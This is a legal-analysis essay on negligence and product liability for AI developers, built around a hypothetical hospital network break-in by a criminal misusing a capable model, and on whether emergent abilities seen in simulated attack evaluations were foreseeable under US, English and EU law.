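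Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones on average, and a model from the same company completed it only two months later. Results from one simulated network can't establish a general rule. But if the hospital developer's own smaller models had been getting halfway through its simulated break-ins, the developer would have had good reason to expect that the next model might finish one.

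## What exactly must a developer have been able to foresee?

Whether the hospital break-in was foreseeable depends on how generally one describes it. The developer would argue that it had to foresee a model of this size completing a break-in that every smaller model had failed. The patients would argue that it only had to foresee criminals using a capable model to attack networks, or even just an unreliable AI system injuring somebody. Each description fits the facts, but each calls for different evidence:

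| What the developer had to foresee | Evidence that would show it | Relevance of the smaller models' failures |
|---|---|---|
| A model of this size completing the whole break-in | A forecast of the model's success rate | High |
| Criminals using the model to break into networks, with injuries as a result | Warnings from security experts, partial success in tests, earlier attacks on hospitals | Moderate |
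| An unreliable AI system physically injuring someone | General knowledge about AI | Very low |

The dispute over emergence matters a great deal under the narrowest description of the harm and hardly at all under the broadest. American lawyers often look for guidance to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It binds a state's courts only where they adopt it. The Restatement acknowledges that no rule can fix how generally to describe a harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think making the defendant pay would be unfair. Courts also tend to describe the harm in different levels of detail when they consider duty, breach and proximate cause.

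### Duty

Under § 7 of the Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A judge may make an exception for a whole class of cases on grounds of principle or policy, but not because a particular injury was hard to foresee. In a state that follows § 7, the developer would have to save its argument about emergence for the later stages, though it could still ask for a policy exception. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers in this way even where misuse of their guns was foreseeable, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

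*Palsgraf* represents the older approach, in which foreseeability limits the duty itself. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," Cardozo wrote. The fireworks were wrapped in plain newspaper, so the guard who dislodged them could foresee at most damage to a parcel, and Mrs Palsgraf was standing well away from it. If Cardozo had described the risk more broadly, as injury to people on the platform from rough handling of passengers, she would have been among those at risk.

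The hospital's patients have an easier case than Mrs Palsgraf did. Patients are the obvious victims when an intruder disables a hospital's computers, and the WannaCry computer worm had already disrupted hospitals in England in 2017. The developer would have to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because it could hardly argue that the victims were.

Abungu divides the states into three groups. Oregon's courts in effect presume that harm was foreseeable at the duty stage. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska follow the Restatement. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, including the relationship between the parties and how the risk arose. Abungu relies on a 2011 survey by the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, which found that courts also disagree about what must be foreseeable. Roughly equal numbers focus on the harm, on harm to the particular plaintiff, on the risk, or on foreseeability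 in general. Most examine the particular injury or risk, and only a handful consistently ask about a broad category.

A judge who examines the particular facts could accept the developer's narrow description and dismiss the case. Kentucky's highest court moved away from this approach in 2013 because, Abungu explains, the court wanted judges to dismiss fewer cases early. New Mexico's highest court removed foreseeability from the duty question in 2014.

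### Breach

At the breach stage, the jury considers all the dangers that the defendant's conduct created. Abungu borrows an example from Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The friends were equally careless because they exposed others to the same risks. Similarly, a jury can judge the hospital developer's decision to release the model by all the misuse it made possible.

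Section 3 of the Restatement weighs the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions. Judge Learned Hand put the comparison into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. A defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss.

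The formula doesn't require harm to be likely, but a defendant may escape liability if the risk was very small. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground, striking a woman on the road outside. Balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for the cricket club. The judges accepted that somebody could have foreseen the accident, but thought the risk so small that a reasonable person could ignore it.

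In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967), the defendant was liable even though the risk was small. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil spread to a wharf where men were welding and caught fire, damaging the wharf and two ships. The ships' owners sued, and the case reached the Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from Australia. The judges found that a competent ship's engineer would have known that the oil could catch fire on water, though only in rare circumstances. Stopping the spill would have cost nothing, so the company operating the *Wagon Mound* had no good reason to ignore even a small risk. These British and Australian cases don't bind American courts, but their reasoning is close to that of § 3.

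Suppose that a successful attack on the hospital would cause a loss of $500 million, and that the developer could prevent it by spending $4 million on testing and safeguards. The answer depends on the estimated probability of the attack:

| Estimated probability | Expected loss | Is it careless to skip the $4 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 million | No |
| 0.8% | $4 million | Break-even |
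| 3% | $15 million | Yes |

An expert who relies on the smaller models' record of complete failure might estimate the probability of a successful attack at 0.1%, while one who looks at how many steps those models finished might estimate 3%. Both consider success very unlikely, but under the formula the developer is careless only on the second estimate, so the choice of metric can matter a great deal at this stage. The jury doesn't need a precise forecast, though. The developer is careless at any probability above 0.8%, so even an estimate as broad as 2% to 20% would be enough.

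Most precautions only reduce a risk. If the testing and safeguards would stop half of such attacks, they are worth $7.5 million at a probability of 3%, and the break-even point rises to 1.6%. The same precautions may also prevent other harms. If they would also prevent $4 million of expected losses from attacks on banks and power companies, the total benefit is $4.5 million even when the hospital attack has a probability of only 0.1%. The developer would then be careless on either expert's estimate. The total therefore depends on how broadly the jury describes the danger, even though the individual probabilities stay the same.

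The developer also doesn't need to know when the ability will arrive. Suppose it is confident that one of its next three models will be able to complete the break-in, but has no idea which. If there is a 10% chance that somebody would use such a model against a hospital, the chance that releasing the next model leads to such an attack is about 3.3%, and the expected loss is about $17 million. The developer couldn't defend itself by showing that nobody could have predicted which model it would be.

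The P in the formula also depends on how many people will try, and it counts only harm that would not have happened without the model, so it differs from the model's success rate on a test. If 100 intruders make independent attempts, each with about a 0.008% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.8%. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate per attempt was below 0.008%, the developer would need about 37,000 trials, all of them failures. Hundreds of failed trials therefore can't establish that the risk was too small to justify the precaution. They may still be the best evidence available, and the patients would have to offer some reason to think the probability was higher.

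These estimates matter less when a precaution is cheap. Running a simulated break-in can cost as little as about $50, as it did with Zero Energy. Building a good simulation costs far more, but the hospital developer already had one. If the developer never tested the larger model in that simulation, the omission could be careless even if the probability of harm was very small.

Legal scholars disagree about how closely courts should or will follow such a calculation. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who argues that people should take more care to avoid physical injury than a cost-benefit test requires, because it damages the victim's ability to direct their own life. On Keating's view, the developer might be careless even at 0.1%. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask narrower questions than the formula suggests. He points out that when an SUV driver hits a pedestrian,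 courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been safer. He expects them to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety practices, but not whether it should have built such a system at all. If he is right, the patients would do better to identify a specific missing test or safeguard than to argue that nobody should have released the model.

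A jury would also have to decide which test results matter. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that no single measure captures how well an AI system performs, and that the right measure depends on the consequences of each kind of error. For a tool that reads medical scans, missing a tumour is usually worse than sending a healthy patient for another scan. He discusses errors in ordinary use, but the same reasoning applies to misuse. A developer can count finished jobs to learn how often customers will get one, but it should also count completed steps if it wants early warning of a dangerous ability. Herbosch adds that developers have a duty to warn users about a system's limits, but a warning would not have protected these patients, because the intruder wanted the harm and the patients weren't users.

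### Proximate cause

Under § 29 of the Restatement, a careless person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In a standard illustration, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter isn't liable for the injury, because the risk that made giving her the gun careless was that she might shoot somebody.

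This rule limits how the risk can be described. The patients must first say what the developer did wrong, and that determines which risk counts. If the developer's carelessness was releasing the model without testing whether it could carry out network attacks, the relevant risk is that someone will use it to attack a network and hurt people. The patients' injuries fall within that risk. But if the only careless act was failing to correct the model's unreliable advice about medicines, the patients couldn't recover for injuries caused by a network attack, even though both problems involve an AI system and injured patients.

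British courts have reached a similar rule by asking whether the injury was of a foreseeable kind. In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961), the owner of the wharf sued over the same fire in Sydney Harbour and lost. The trial judge found that the company operating the ship could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. The company could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but the Privy Council treated fire as a different kind of damage.

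The two lawsuits over the fire ended differently largely because the courts had different evidence. The wharf owner's own workers had been welding near the oil, so its lawyers could not argue that a careful person would have expected a fire without showing that their client was careless too, which at the time would have defeated its claim. The ships' owners could make that argument without hurting their case. Lawsuits over a single AI attack could also end differently if one court heard only about failed break-ins and another heard that the models had been finishing more steps with each release.

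Two British cases about burns show how much the description of the harm can matter:

- In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, and the paraffin vapour exploded. One of the boys, aged eight, fell in and suffered severe burns. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp. The House of Lords held that the boy could recover.
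- In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of very hot liquid. It caused no harmful splash. A minute or two later, however, a chemical reaction that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt and burn a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal ruled for the factory, because a splash was foreseeable and the eruption was not.

The injured man in *Doughty* would probably have won if the judges had asked whether "burns from hot liquid" were foreseeable, and the boy in *Hughes* would probably have lost if the question had been about "burns from an exploding lamp".

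The developer would compare itself to the factory in *Doughty*, because its larger model also had a property nobody had observed before. The patients would rely on *Hughes* and argue that criminals using AI to attack networks were a familiar danger, so the model's new ability affected only how the harm came about. The patients have the better comparison. Nobody in the factory had reason to think the cover could make the liquid erupt, whereas the developer ran simulated break-ins because it thought a model might one day complete one. *Doughty* would help a developer more if its model caused injury through a mechanism that no one in the field had thought to test.

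American courts sometimes find harm foreseeable even when an unlikely chain of events caused it. Abungu cites a 1938 New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander as workers were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable. But he notes that most state courts expect juries to consider the particular injury to the particular plaintiff. A claim can fail because the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected.

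The developer could still argue that the intruder's crime broke the chain of causation. The patients could reply that under Section 29, if the danger of misuse made the release careless, the developer can be liable for harm from that misuse. Herbosch also expects arguments about intervening acts to play little part in AI cases. He relies on the theory of "enabling torts", under which carelessly making another person's negligence possible can itself be a wrong. But the theory has critics, and he mainly discusses careless users. Some courts may be more reluctant to hold a company responsible for a deliberate crime.

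### Abungu's case for broad categories

Abungu wants courts to settle the description in advance at the duty stage. His proposal covers lawsuits against developers for personal injuries caused by their AI agents, if those agents can carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision. A judge would treat an injury as foreseeable if it resulted from the agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Plaintiffs wouldn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the particular failure. In states that follow the Restatement, he would allow policy exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security.

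He illustrates this with a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly postpones surgery for a heart patient, who dies. In a state that examines the particular facts, the developer might end the case before trial by arguing that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Under Abungu's rule, the case would go ahead as a death caused by malfunction, and a jury would decide whether the developer had been careful. The patients in the break-in would get past the duty stage in the same way, because the intruder misused a model that could complete a long attack.

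He justifies this on the ground that developers choose to build unpredictable systems. He draws on work by Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar about abstraction, the engineer's practice of leaving some things out when defining a problem. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies water and beans as inputs and ignores where they come from. AI developers similarly define success as accuracy and leave out whether anyone can explain or predict the result. He argues that they could have used simpler, more transparent methods, such as decision trees or small neural networks, and that they also choose to let a system act on its own. He concludes that it would be unfair to let them escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability they created. He compares this to cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof to defendants whose conduct had made proof difficult.

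Abungu considers several replies. One is that developers spend heavily on understanding their models, but he sees this as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. Another is that the whole industry builds models this way. He answers that courts have often found common practices careless.

A harder problem for his argument is that decision trees and small networks can't do what a general-purpose model does. The developer's real choice was therefore whether to build a general-purpose model at all, the sort of question Weil expects courts to avoid. Choosing an unpredictable design is a reason, in fairness, to make the developer bear the cost of a particular harm, but it doesn't prove that anyone could have foreseen that harm. The choice does support a narrower argument about breach. A developer that knows it can't predict what its next model will be able to do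 has a strong reason to test that model before releasing it.

Abungu treats the sudden jumps in ability that Wei and colleagues described as an established problem, and never mentions the argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the jumps may come from the scoring. His proposal about duty holds in both cases, because developers chose to build systems that have these jumps if they are real, and have less of an excuse if the scoring produces them. The omission matters more for breach and proximate cause, where he would leave the law as it is. Juries would hear evidence about what the developer could have predicted, and the developer could cite his account of emergence in its defence.

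He also treats two kinds of unpredictability as one. Perhaps nobody can predict what a finished agent will do on a given day, as in his scheduling example. A developer may also be unable to predict which abilities its next model will have. More transparent designs might help with the first problem, but the research on emergence is about the second. Once a model exists, the developer can test it for emergent abilities, even if nobody fully understands how it works.

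### Do broad categories make everything foreseeable?

Other scholars also favour describing the harm broadly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a "capacious concept of foreseeability" for proximate cause. As Abungu summarises it, a developer would be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that existing tort rules are flexible enough for harms caused by AI, though some may need adjusting.

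Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion without asking for a new rule. He argues that negligence law already requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and that people who use AI know it makes mistakes. He thinks scholars who see a special problem here are exaggerating how unusual the technology is. But his argument depends on AI systems being limited to specific tasks, with obvious dangers such as a wrong analysis or a car crash. He accepts that more capable systems might cause kinds of harm that nobody could have predicted.

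General-purpose models already fit Herbosch's assumption badly. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes models that work as programmers, research assistants and customer-service staff, and no short list of dangers covers all those uses. Still, a new ability doesn't necessarily create a new category of harm. Criminals were breaking into hospital networks long before AI could help them, so Herbosch's conclusion still holds for the patients even if his assumption about AI doesn't.

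One objection is that a broad enough category makes any harm foreseeable. Every developer knows that an AI system might injure someone, so if the law requires only that knowledge, foreseeability no longer separates careless developers from unlucky ones. Abungu discusses a related criticism by Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that removing foreseeability from duty asks too much of people, and that nobody can take precautions against a danger they can't anticipate. He replies that courts would still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and proximate cause. He also thinks developers could respond with general precautions, such as more transparent designs, and that compensating injured people is a legitimate aim in itself.

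Considering foreseeability at the later stages answers much of the objection. Knowing that AI might injure someone doesn't give a jury a probability to compare with the cost of a precaution. To prove breach, the patients would need evidence about this kind of attack and about what testing or safeguards could have achieved. Broad categories would therefore let more cases reach a jury without deciding who wins them. However, a careful developer might still have to pay for an expensive trial to prove it was careful, or pay to settle.

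Very narrow descriptions cause the opposite problem, because any accident looks unforeseeable when described in enough detail. Nobody could have predicted that this intruder would attack this hospital on that day. The most defensible description matches the precaution the developer allegedly failed to take. Here that precaution is testing for network attacks, which protects people whichever hospital the intruder chooses and whichever model first succeeds. On that description, the patients have to show that the chance of a model succeeding was high enough to justify the test, but not that anyone could have predicted the jump from the last failed model to the successful one.

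Some scholars would avoid much of this argument through strict liability, which makes developers pay even when they were careful. Herbosch thinks it should be the general rule, with exceptions where a user made an informed choice to take the risk or where the system brings large benefits to other people. Weil also prefers strict liability and helped design Rhode Island Senate Bill 358. The bill would make a developer liable when its system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, but only if the user neither intended nor could have foreseen that conduct. The bill wouldn't help the hospital's patients, because the intruder intended the attack.

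Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model behaved in a way closely analogous to a serious crime, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. A network break-in would seem to qualify, though the developer could object that its model had done exactly what the intruder asked. He also notes that California now forbids defendants from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI acted autonomously. That rule doesn't obviously stop a developer from arguing instead that nobody could have foreseen the ability. Courts have had few chances to decide such questions. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first lawsuits over harm linked to a chatbot, but by January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle.

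## Which scientific knowledge counts, and as of what date?

However a court describes the harm, it must judge the developer by what a careful developer could have known when it acted. That includes constructive knowledge, meaning facts the law treats the developer as knowing because a reasonable developer in its position would have discovered them. The release date may therefore matter as much as the choice of metric. A break-in that hardly anyone expected from a model in 2022 might be easy to foresee from one released in 2026.

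### Judging an old decision by later knowledge

In October 1947, two men had minor operations at a hospital in Chesterfield, England, and were left paralysed from the waist down. The hospital stored its glass ampoules of spinal anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, to keep germs on the glass from contaminating the needle. Phenol had seeped into the anaesthetic through cracks too fine to see.

The men lost their case in the Court of Appeal (*Roe v Minister of Health*, 1954). The anaesthetist knew that phenol was dangerous in the spine and had checked each ampoule for cracks. He didn't know that such a check could miss a crack, and neither did most competent anaesthetists in 1947. A book first drew British doctors' attention to the risk in 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles".

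The anaesthetist relied on an inspection that could not reveal the danger. The hospital developer may have done the same if it concluded from 50 failed simulated break-ins that its models could never succeed. But statisticians have long known that 50 failures are weak evidence that success is impossible, and AI researchers had applied the point to language models by 2023. A developer that made this mistake in 2026 would be more like an anaesthetist who still relied on visual inspection after reading the 1951 book.

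Hindsight can also affect the choice of metric. After the break-in, the patients' expert could try dozens of graded metrics on the old models and pick one that rises smoothly up to the released model. That curve would show that the data contained a warning, but not that a careful developer would have chosen that metric in advance. The expert's evidence would be much stronger if it used only the earlier models' results and methods that researchers had published before the release.

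### An expert's knowledge and the duty to test

American courts expect more of a manufacturer than the English court expected of a hospital doctor. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 until 1969, when doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis, a lung disease caused by asbestos dust. In the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968.

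The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Texas law, rejected the argument. It held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, which meant they had to keep up with research. Doctors had published dozens of articles on asbestos and health before 1935. Manufacturers also had to test their own products, in proportion to the danger, and couldn't wait for others to report harm. None of these manufacturers had tested how its product affected insulation workers.

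The manufacturers did have one reassuring study. In 1945, researchers found only three cases of asbestosis among insulation workers in Navy shipyards and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to 25 years or more to appear. A careful reader could have spotted this weakness in 1945, and the researchers themselves had recommended ventilation and masks. A 1965 study of 1,522 insulation workers found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and in over 90% of those with more than 40 years' experience. An AI developer's reassurance is weak in the same way if it cut its simulated break-ins short and counted them as failures.

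*Borel* doesn't fit the hospital case exactly. The manufacturers lost under strict liability, although the Fifth Circuit explained that the foreseeability test for missing warnings is essentially the same as in negligence. The ruling also concerned warnings to the people who handled the product, and such warnings would not have helped the hospital's patients. Some American courts also treat a failure to test as part of a claim about a product's design or warnings, not as a separate wrong.

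A manufacturer can raise the state-of-the-art defence if it had no way of finding the danger. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning*, a 1991 California Supreme Court case about asbestos, the manufacturers pleaded that even leading scientists could not have known of the danger when the products were sold. The court allowed such evidence in failure-to-warn claims, even under strict liability.

In the hospital case, the developer would have to explain why nobody could have found the ability by testing the finished model. That would be difficult if the developer had a working simulation and didn't use it. The defence would be much stronger if the model had failed a long and varied set of simulated break-ins, and the intruder had succeeded with a technique invented after the release.

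### When the whole industry does the same

If a developer argues that it tested as much as its competitors did, the usual reply is the Second Circuit's decision in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts, but the captains' own radio receivers weren't working. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A federal court in Wisconsin cited the decision in 2023.

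The forecast was also imprecise. The evening broadcast predicted strengthening winds and rain, and Hand accepted that this gave little warning of a gale of 40 to 50 miles an hour. He still thought a prudent captain would have taken shelter. Four other tows had already done so, partly because of a milder forecast that morning. In the same way, an imprecise forecast of a model's abilities could give a developer reason to delay a release and run more tests.

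*Roe* and *The T.J. Hooper* differ on precautions that only some people take, but they can be reconciled because every tug captain knew about storms, whereas the anaesthetist in *Roe* didn't know about invisible cracks. Some British hospitals dyed the phenol a deep colour, which would probably have exposed the leak, but the Court of Appeal refused to infer carelessness from that alone. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand wrote that the tug owners who thought receivers necessary were right and the others were too slack. The patients can rely on his ruling if other developers test their finished models on simulated attacks and the danger of criminal misuse was already well known.

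### What a careful developer could have read

A developer with an expert's knowledge would have followed the public research on emergence and testing. By the end of each year, that research would have included the following:

| Year | Published findings | Lesson for a developer whose smaller models had all failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Wei and colleagues: larger models can have abilities that smaller ones gave no sign of | The next model may succeed |
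| 2023 | Schaeffer and colleagues, Hu and colleagues: all-or-nothing scores and small tests can hide progress | Record partial progress and run many more attempts |
| 2024 | Snell and colleagues: fine-tuning can reveal some abilities early | Try fine-tuning the smaller models |
| 2025 | Sinha and colleagues: small gains in reliability make much longer tasks possible. Lourie and colleagues: trends on single tasks are often irregular | Expect fast progress on long tasks, and don't rely on a forecast alone |
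| 2026 | AISI: models completed simulated network attacks soon after an earlier one had averaged half the steps | Test every new model on break-ins before release |

Even the first row gives the developer little help, because an ability that nobody can predict from smaller models is a reason to test the larger one. A developer sued over a 2022 release would do better to argue that no model was then close to completing a long attack, so the probability of harm was very small, though it could no longer argue this by late 2026.

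Courts would also have to decide how quickly a developer should act on new research. A preprint that appeared a week before the release is weaker evidence than a finding that other teams have had a year to check. But a developer may know more than the public does. If its staff had already seen a model complete most of a break-in, the jury could consider that.

Dates after release are also relevant, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw it at any time. Suppose it released the model in January 2026, AISI reported the first complete attack by another model in April, and the intruder struck in August. The patients could accept that the January decision was reasonable but argue that the developer was careless to keep offering the model after April without further tests. That argument is weaker if the developer published the model's parameters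 in January, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### When published experts disagree

English law gives professionals some room to choose between competing views. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor isn't negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, even if others disagree. A developer might claim the same freedom to side with one group of researchers on emergence. In US federal courts and many state courts, the judge checks whether each expert's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear, and the jury then weighs the competing experts.

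But neither view of emergence would excuse the developer from testing. If abilities do appear suddenly, the developer can't rely on the smaller models' record. If the apparent jumps in ability come from the scoring, it should have used more sensitive tests.

The cost comparison from the breach stage leads to a similar answer. The two experts' estimates were 0.1% and 3%, and the $4 million precaution was worth its cost above 0.8%. If the developer thinks the 3% estimate has only a one in four chance of being right, its overall estimate is 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 0.1%, or about 0.83%, and the expected loss is about $4.1 million. The developer would then be careless to skip the precaution, even though it thinks the more worried expert is probably wrong.

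Uncertainty can't justify unlimited testing, though. A developer that had to rule out every imaginable harm from a general-purpose model could never release anything. The duty in *Borel* is more workable because the effort has to match the danger, and doctors had described the danger long before. In *Roe*, the anaesthetist had no particular reason to investigate invisible cracks. The hospital developer is closer to the asbestos manufacturers, since it had built a simulation to look for this ability. It would have a better excuse for missing a harm that no researcher had suggested.

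### The European Union's no-fault rules

In the EU, injured people can also sue without proving carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products, which now include software. The directive leaves negligence claims under national law intact, so the patients could bring both kinds of claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the no-fault rules cover injuries to people but not lost money, so the hospital couldn't use them to recover its lost income.

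The patients would have to prove that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. That could be difficult, because a product isn't defective merely because a criminal used it. The patients would probably point to missing safeguards. Foreseeability would still matter, because courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it is defective. But the patients wouldn't have to show that the developer was careless, and the intruder's part in causing the harm wouldn't reduce what the developer owed.

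Article 11 gives the manufacturer a defence if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive, which the new one replaces, had a similar defence, which the European Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997). British law had based the defence on what a producer of similar products might be expected to discover, and the European Commission objected that this reintroduced negligence. The court found no breach, because British judges could still read the law in line with the directive. But the court held that the relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, whatever the industry's usual practice, as long as it was accessible when the product went on sale.

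Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, thought that even one isolated expert opinion could defeat the defence. He excluded research that a producer could not realistically have found, such as a study published only in a local Chinese-language journal in Manchuria. AI researchers post most of their work online in English, so a developer could rarely rely on this exception for published research, but it could do so for a rival company's unpublished test results.

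An English judgment from 2001, *A v National Blood Authority*, went further. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when nobody could screen blood for the virus. In a passage reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, the judge described the defence as an "escape clause" from no-fault liability. He ruled that it didn't apply, because doctors knew that some blood was infected, even though they couldn't tell which. On that reasoning, once researchers know that new models can have unexpected dangerous abilities, a developer can't use the defence just because nobody could tell which model would have one. EU courts don't have to follow the English ruling, however.

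Under the 1985 rules, the date that counted was when the product went into circulation. Article 11 of the new directive adds the period in which the product remains within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control while it can still supply software updates. A developer that hosts its own model will therefore probably have to keep up with research after release.

Member states can exclude the defence and hold manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. They may keep existing laws of this kind if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely under the 1985 directive. A new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of products, justified by the public interest and proportionate. The member state must also normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could try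 to introduce such an exclusion for certain AI systems.

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which doesn't expressly mention software. Countries have until 9 December to change their laws, and at least one is late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's consultation on its draft law ended on 12 November and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until a country passes its law, injured people generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, but its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

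Fault-based claims are still mostly a matter for national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). One gap concerns harm during testing, because the no-fault rules give a manufacturer a complete defence if it neither sold the product nor put it into service. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are divided over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

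### Does testing create evidence for plaintiffs?

A rule based on what developers could have known may discourage them from finding out. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that ordinary people can't foresee how an AI system will fail, because its mistakes don't resemble human ones. One example is a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because it had not learned that people cross roads away from crossings. Whether such a failure is foreseeable depends largely on how diligently the system's creators study it, and they have little incentive to do so.

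Rane would have courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and leave it to the developer to produce evidence about its own system. A developer that did this by publishing detailed tests, letting independent experts test the system on realistic uses and sharing the data and code behind the results would have more protection from lawsuits. In low-risk or extraordinary cases, she would also allow safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions.

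The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have all published safety reports that include tests of how their systems could go wrong, contrary to her claim that they publish none. The incentive problem is still real, because a report that a model completed two of 100 simulated break-ins would be among the first documents the patients' lawyers asked for. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an injury as proof of carelessness, but no equally general rule protects test results from before the injury.

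Whether a developer saves money by not testing depends on how likely it is to lose a lawsuit without a test. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test would reveal a 3% chance of an attack causing a $500 million loss, so the expected harm is $15 million. If the developer skips the test and has a 20% chance of losing the lawsuit after an attack, it expects to pay $3 million. If it tests, spends $4 million on safeguards that stop half the attacks and then has only a 10% chance of losing, it expects to pay $4.75 million, so skipping the test is cheaper. But if the chance of losing without a test is 50%, skipping it has an expected cost of $7.5 million and testing is cheaper. Running the test and ignoring the result is the most expensive option, with an expected cost of $12 million if the chance of losing is 80%.

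The incentive therefore depends on how reliably courts punish a failure to test. *Borel* strengthens it, because a manufacturer can't plead ignorance of what reasonable tests would have revealed. The patients would still have to prove what those tests would have shown. That may be easier with an AI model than with most products, since an expert can run the same model years later if the developer has kept a copy. The expert would have to use only the tools and methods available at release, to avoid hindsight.

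The EU's no-fault rules give developers less reason to avoid testing. A developer that withholds relevant evidence after a court orders disclosure faces a presumption that its product was defective. A developer that never ran tests has no results to disclose, but this doesn't help it prove the state-of-the-art defence, which depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the developer knew.

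## Which measures of capability do laws and company safety rules use?

Lawmakers and AI companies have already had to choose which measurements should trigger safety duties. Patients suing over a break-in could cite these rules as evidence of what the developer should have foreseen, but each type of rule gives a different kind of warning:

| Rule | What triggers extra duties | When a developer can know |
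|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Before training starts |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10²⁶ operations, including post-training | Usually before training starts |
| EU Code of Practice | A level of risk defined by what the model can do | After testing, with an estimate beforehand |
| Company safety frameworks | A real-world effect, such as helping novices make a biological weapon | After testing, and often only as a matter of judgment |

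### Computing power

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the main duties are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, though it can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

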